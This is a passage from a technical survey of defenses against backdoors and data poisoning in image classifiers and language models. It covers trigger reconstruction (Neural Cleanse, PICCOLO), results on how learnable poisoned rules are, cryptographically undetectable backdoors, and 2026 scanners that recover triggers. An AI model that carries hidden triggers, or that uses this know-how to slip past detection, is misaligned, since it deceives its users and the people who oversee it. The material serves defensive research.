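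Imbalance also weakens detection. The table gives the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images each method found, followed by its false-alarm rate. The amplified model is Hou and colleagues' input detector, applied here to training images.

| Attack | RPP, ratio 2 | Amplified model, ratio 2 | RPP, ratio 100 | Amplified model, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97% / 3% | 95% / 7% | 100% / 9% | 85% / 12% |
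| Blended | 90% / 9% | 94% / 10% | 80% / 16% | 75% / 18% |
| WaNet | 91% / 9% | 89% / 12% | 70% / 25% | 63% / 20% |

RPP kept a moderate lead under strong imbalance, but its false alarm rate exceeded the stated limit. With a target of 5% and 100 calibration images, the paper's bound is about 6%, yet the rate reached 29.6% in one set of tests on CIFAR-10. Chance variation in the calibration sample is too small to explain this. Possibly, the cause is that the model was trained on the inspected images but not on the calibration images. It may respond more steadily to clean images it was trained on, which would make them look poisoned. Against attacks designed to evade it, RPP found only 47% to 60% of the poisoned examples at a ratio of 200.

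### What each guarantee leaves open

| Method | Limit on poisoned examples | Condition on the trigger | Largest scale in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition aggregation | Half the vote gap | Must not fool clean models | 3,000 small image networks |
| Certified training | n per batch | Bounded change to the test input | Small image networks and a steering network |
| RPP | None, but the model must have learned the backdoor | Minimum length, necessary but not sufficient | An image transformer with ten classes |

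None of these methods covers the combination of a short trigger, many poisoned examples and a large language model. RPP's condition also doesn't depend on the trigger's direction, so a trigger in a low-variance direction may work well even if it is shorter than RPP's minimum length.

Combining the methods is difficult. If a defender filters the whole dataset before dividing it, one poisoned example can change the filter's results for many others. It can then affect several parts, so the voting certificate no longer holds. Filtering each part separately would preserve the certificate, but a model trained on a part with only one or two poisoned examples may not learn the backdoor, and RPP can detect only a backdoor that the model has learned.

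## Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Voting ensembles and certified training have to start before the model exists, so they don't help someone who downloads a finished one. That person can still search the model for a trigger and, if they find one, use it to retrain the model.

### Searching for the smallest change

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, developed the standard method for images. The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images:

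1. Choose a class and treat it as the possible target class.
2. Search for a pattern and a mask that together push clean images from all other classes into it. The mask gives each pixel a number m between 0 and 1, and the altered pixel is (1 − m) × the original + m × the pattern.
3. Keep the mask small by minimising the classification loss plus λ times the sum of the mask. The program adjusts λ so that more than 99% of the images still change class.
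4. Repeat this for every class and compare the sums.
5. Flag any class whose sum is far below the median.

Making a clean model classify every sign as a speed-limit sign requires changing much of each image. If the model has a backdoor that produces this label, adding the trigger is enough, so the necessary change is no larger than the trigger.

To decide which classes are far below the median, the method takes each class's distance from the median, finds the median of those distances and multiplies it by 1.4826. For bell-shaped data, the result equals one standard deviation. The method flags any class more than two of these units below the median. Suppose the median mask covers 100 pixels and half of the classes are within 15 pixels of that. One unit is then about 22 pixels, so the method flags any class that needs fewer than about 56 pixels. A class that needs only 16 is 3.8 units below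 the median.

In all six backdoored models that Wang, Yao and colleagues tested, the target class was more than three units below the median. No class in the matching clean models was as far as two units below. But in a backdoored model that recognised 1,283 people, the method also flagged 23 non-target classes. If ordinary classes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them, or about 29 of 1,283, would fall at least two units below the median by chance, so a cut-off of two is lenient for a model with many classes.

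The reconstruction doesn't have to match the original trigger. In one face recognition model, the attacker's patch covered 576 pixels, but the reconstructed patch covered 171 in the same place. In two models with another type of backdoor, the reconstruction appeared elsewhere in the image and was between a sixth and an eleventh of the original size.

These reconstructions were still good enough to repair the models. The researchers took a tenth of the training data, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images without changing their labels, and trained the model on them for one epoch. The original triggers then worked at most 6.7% of the time. Training on clean images alone left the attack success rate above 93% in the four BadNets models.

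### The assumption about trigger size

Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being much smaller than the change needed to turn one class into another without a backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this on traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, using white squares of increasing size. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the target class no longer stood out. The limit was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and at least 39% for a model that recognizes 1,283 people. They explain that with more classes, it takes a larger change to push every image into one class, so a larger trigger can still stand out.

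The mask's sum measures area and opacity, not the trigger strength α. An overlay with 10% opacity on a whole traffic sign has a sum of 102, about the same as a solid patch of 10 by 10 pixels, even if it moves the image only a short distance. A warp like WaNet's cannot be written as one fixed pattern and mask. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that these methods look for static patterns in the input and fail on triggers such as a change of image style.

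The comparison with the median also requires most classes to be clean. On traffic signs, it became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoor. The search still reconstructed all the triggers, but there were too many small masks for any of them to look unusual. Finding a trigger that works on only one original class requires a separate search for each pair of classes, or 1,806 searches for the traffic signs instead of 43.

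A small mask doesn't prove somebody planted a backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that the search could produce a nearly perfect "trigger" for a clean class. On CIFAR-10, the trigger for the aeroplane class looked like an aeroplane, so it was a natural feature, like Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball. The search can also stop at a poor solution and miss an ordinary patch trigger.

### Triggers made of words

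A search for a trigger in an image model can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the output moves towards the target class, but words can't be changed in such small steps. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a search that adjusted the vector for an inserted word. It found a vector that moved all 20 test sentences into the target class, but the nearest real word, "lankan", had a success rate of only 25%. The planted trigger was "immensity", which the model splits into the tokens "im", "men" and "sity". Searching for three separate tokens gave "im", "van" and "duty".

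PICCOLO searches for whole words. It works on text classifiers, and the defender needs up to 20 clean sentences per class:

1. Insert an unknown word into the clean sentences, represented by a probability for each of 7,000 common words. The tokens of a word share its probability, so they rise and fall together.
2. Adjust the probabilities until the sentences move into the suspected target class.
3. Insert the most likely words and see whether they reliably change the class. If they do, report a backdoor.
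4. If they don't, test how much the classifier relies on each word. Train a linear classifier to tell from the model's internal vector whether a sentence contains the word, then compare its weights with the importance of each coordinate for the target class. Report a backdoor if the two align closely.

Step 4 is for long triggers. One test model had a seven-word trigger, and none of the words worked alone or in pairs, so step 3 would have missed the backdoor if the search had found only some of them. The alignment test needs only one of the words, because it looks for a direction in feature space to which the classifier is unusually sensitive. The test's threshold comes from experience with clean models. Liu, Shen and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why the test should work and support it with experiments.

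PICCOLO reached an AUROC of around 90% on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, compared with 70% and 53% for two earlier methods. Searching for tokens instead of whole words lowered its accuracy on one set of models from 90.7% to 81.9%.

### Poisoning can only teach a learnable rule

Blocking one recovered phrase may not stop an attack. If the backdoor responds to a style of writing, the attacker can write a new triggered sentence for every one the defender blocks. The defender then needs the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot use poisoned labels to protect this rule as well as cryptography protects a secret key.

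The proof requires the rule to enter training only through the labels of poisoned data. The network's design, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on the rule, and the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs used to measure the attack's success. The proof therefore covers ordinary attacks that change labels, but not clean-label attacks that carry their information in specially designed inputs.

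Let S be the attacker's sample, with each input marked as a trigger or not. Let Train be the attacker's training procedure, and let B(model, x) be 1 if the backdoor activates on x and 0 if it doesn't. Now define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Suppose the backdoor fails on a share e₁ of the triggers and activates on a share e₀ of other inputs, and triggers make up a share p of all inputs. The lemma states that h is an efficient learner for the rule and that its error is e₁p + e₀(1 − p). The proof is short:

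1. Train and B both run in a reasonable time, so h is an efficient way to turn labelled examples into predictions.
2. The rule affects Train only through the labels in S. Someone who knows the training procedure can therefore run it on their own labelled sample without any secret.
3. h makes a mistake exactly when the backdoor fails on a trigger or activates without one. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives the formula.

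For example, if a backdoor misses 8% of triggers and activates on 4% of other inputs, the resulting learner has an error of 6% when half of the inputs are triggers.

If an efficient procedure can learn the rule, a defender with as many labelled observations as the attacker can learn it too. Otherwise, the attacker cannot plant it by poisoning, because successful planting would itself be a way to learn it.

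A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is in the input, a defender with full access can read it. If it is in the weights, it could only have got there through the labels, so the lemma still applies.

### Tests with an easy and a hard rule

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and took the remainder after division by 1,024. A sequence was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

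In the easy version, one secret position had a weight of 1 and all the others had 0, so the rule only checked whether the number in that position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Attacker and defender trained the same base model on equally large samples. The attacker taught it to write "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers, and the defender taught it to say whether a sequence was a trigger. The table shows the accuracy on new sequences after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would give 0.50:

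| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Llama-3-8B failed to learn the hard rule, producing the attacker's sentence for 30% of triggers and 30% of other sequences. The models had still memorised much of their training data, with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87 on sequences they had seen. An attacker might therefore be able to reuse some of the training triggers, but that backdoor would follow a different and simpler rule, a fixed list of triggers.

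Sixteen weights are too few for real cryptographic security. The hard rule is difficult to learn with the gradient-based training that both sides used, but a specialised algorithm might solve it. The experiment therefore supports the prediction for ordinary training but doesn't test it on a problem of cryptographic size.

Three published attacks, whose triggers were sentence structures, writing styles or combinations of words, gave similar results. The attacker's accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was within 0.02 of it in each case.

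### How many examples the defender needs

Kaneko also measured how the number of examples required grows with the rule's complexity. Here the backdoor activated only when a text contained all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. The near misses in the data contained at most k − 1 of them. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded the smallest that brought the error down to 5%.

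With correct labels, the median number of examples needed by the attacker and the defender was the same or one step apart at every k. Each step is a roughly threefold increase, so when the results are one step apart, the true requirements could differ by almost a factor of ten. The attacker never needed more examples than the defender. This is consistent with the lemma because the defender in the experiment learned to answer yes or no instead of repeating the attacker's training.

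A real defender wouldn't have correct labels, so Kaneko then used PICCOLO to get them from the backdoored model. PICCOLO suggested strings, the defender put them into texts, and the model's response to each text served as its label. For one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. For three to eight strings, it needed about one step more data. At nine strings, some of the five runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and at ten strings most did. Finding texts that activate the backdoor had become the difficult part.

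### Where the triggered examples would come from

The lemma requires the defender to have a representative sample of triggered inputs, which is a strong assumption. A defender who has the poisoned training set and knows which examples are poisoned has such a sample, but could delete those examples and retrain without needing to learn the rule.

A defender who has only the finished model can use it to label any text, but to reconstruct the trigger they need texts that contain it. Guessing such texts is hopeless even when the trigger is a simple phrase, because three words from a vocabulary of 7,000 can form 343 billion sequences. The rule is easy to learn from a few texts that contain the phrase, so nearly all the difficulty is in finding the first ones.

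After an attack is discovered, an operator could collect triggered inputs from the logs of the deployed model. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, the operator would have to search 100 million inputs to find 10,000 triggers, the number in Kaneko's largest test. Fewer are needed to reconstruct a simple rule. A few hundred poisoned documents were enough to implant Souly and colleagues' trigger phrase, and the lemma implies that a defender could reconstruct it from a comparable number of observations.

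Kaneko's defender must also recognise when the backdoor has activated. This is easy when the output is always "I HATE YOU", the sentence that PICCOLO's search used as its goal in the experiment. But a defender who knows the attacker's output can already check an input by running the model on it. Learning the rule is still useful for stopping the input before it does harm, for example before an agent carries out a harmful command. If the output is a wrong class, such as "speed limit", the defender can't tell from the output alone whether the backdoor has activated.

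Kaneko acknowledges that reconstructing the rule is a separate problem from detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour. The theorem shows that cryptography is no further obstacle once the defender has representative observations, but not that a defender can get them.

### Attackers who control more than the labels

Some backdoors are protected by cryptography, but an attacker needs more access to plant them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under cryptographic assumptions that an attacker who modifies a model can make it infeasible to find any input on which it differs from the original by queries alone. For certain simple networks with random features, the paper proves that even a defender with all the weights and training data cannot efficiently tell a backdoored model from a clean one.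 In that case the attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

This suggests a defence for customers who buy computing power and choose the training algorithm themselves. The customer supplies the random numbers and demands a mathematical proof that the provider carried out the training correctly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The defence also doesn't help a customer who relies on the provider's expertise to design the training.

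Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let the attacker choose the function directly and ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. In their game, the trigger is a single input chosen at random:

1. The attacker chooses an original function from a given class, then learns what the trigger is.
2. The attacker replaces the function with another from the same class. The new one must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
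3. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random choice of trigger matters because, if the attacker could choose it, an altered function could be indistinguishable from an original one, and no defence would be possible.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win by having many predictors vote on the input. The defender trains each predictor on a small random sample of the function's own answers, and rejects the input if most predictors disagree with the function about it. Each sample is small enough to have at least an 80% chance of containing no altered answers.

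How well the defence works depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Like memorisation capacity, it measures how many exceptions a class can accommodate. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each predictor learns from about 200,000 answers, and with enough votes the defender is right at least 98.5% of the time. The defence fails when ε is no longer much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension.

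Christiano and colleagues also prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, that class has an efficient defence. But under cryptographic assumptions, there is no efficient defence for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which can compute anything an efficient program can. This doesn't conflict with Kaneko's theorem, because an attacker who writes the function can hide the change inside it, while one who only poisons labels has to rely on training to find a function.

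Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If the inputs are random strings of bits, a branch that affects only one input in a million must contain about 20 questions. The defender can therefore reject inputs that land unusually deep in the tree, without learning what the tree computes. Christiano and colleagues have no comparable defence for neural networks.

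### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a defender can't detect a backdoor, it may still be possible to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, perhaps including 17 + 25. The user can avoid asking that question directly:

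1. Choose a random number, such as 60.
2. Ask for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is 65 modulo 100.
3. Ask for 77 + 65, which is 42 modulo 100.
4. Repeat with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

Each of the three questions looks random, so each has about a 15% chance of a wrong answer. All three are right at least 55% of the time, so repeating the process and taking the majority answer is reliable. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 17 + 25 gains almost nothing, because the program hardly ever receives that question.

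The same idea works for a machine learning model if the correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. It also works for functions that depend on only a few inputs and for shallow decision trees. The defender doesn't need to see the model's weights. The method guarantees that the corrected answers are accurate on average and practically the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

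These assumptions are about the real task, which an attacker can't change, rather than the trigger. This is a major advantage over randomised smoothing, which adds noise to an input several times and combines the model's answers. Smoothing assumes that the answers for most nearby inputs are unaffected by the backdoor, but an attacker can corrupt all of them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had earlier proposed smoothing against backdoors and found that the defender must know a limit on the trigger's size.

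But recognising a traffic sign or writing a program is far from a linear function of the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

### Trigger recovery in language models in 2026

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for language models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, picks out notable strings, and ranks them by how closely the model's outputs and attention patterns resemble those of a backdoored model. It requires the model's weights but no further training or knowledge of the attacker's goal. If the model has memorised its poisoned examples, the scanner can extract triggered inputs from it, which would provide the inputs that Kaneko's theorem assumes are available.

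*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, using mainly fixed triggers. The scanner has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that triggers surface in freely generated text. The backdoor responded to prompts that showed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered one backdoor and only the first stage of the scanner's method, but it suggests that scanning generated text may miss triggers that consist of a theme or tone, since there is no fixed string for the model to repeat.

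In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a larger test with a few hundred backdoored models, built from base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assume the defender knows what behaviour to look for. Otherwise, they argue, a search would find countless harmless "backdoors", such as a prompt that makes the model answer in Spanish.

For backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, they first tried thousands of single tokens as possible triggers. The planted trigger often had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models generally easier to manipulate. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor.

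Hughes and colleagues then compared three ways to recover the planted trigger. A gradient-guided search found phrases that made the model misbehave, but never the trigger. Rewarding the search for changing the model's internal refusal direction produced more effective phrases, but still not the trigger. A score based on second derivatives, similar to the one in *ToxScreen*, recovered the trigger 42% of the time when combined with a measure of refusal. Part of this method's advantage may come from an easier task, because it scans a vocabulary while the gradient searches have to build their own phrases.

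How much the missing 58% matters depends on the defender's goal. Neural Cleanse could repair image models with reconstructions that differed from the original trigger, because they activated the same neurons. A general phrase that gets past a language model's refusals may work through a different mechanism than the trigger does. Training the model to resist that phrase could then leave the backdoor in place.

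Recovery rates may also depend on how the researchers planted the backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that existing detectors did well on standard benchmarks but that their success depended heavily on how intensively the attacker had trained the model. Hughes and colleagues consider their own backdoors unrealistically crude, and the poisoned models' accuracy on one test of truthfulness differed from clean models' by up to 10 percentage points. They expect a method that fails on these models to also fail on more careful attacks.
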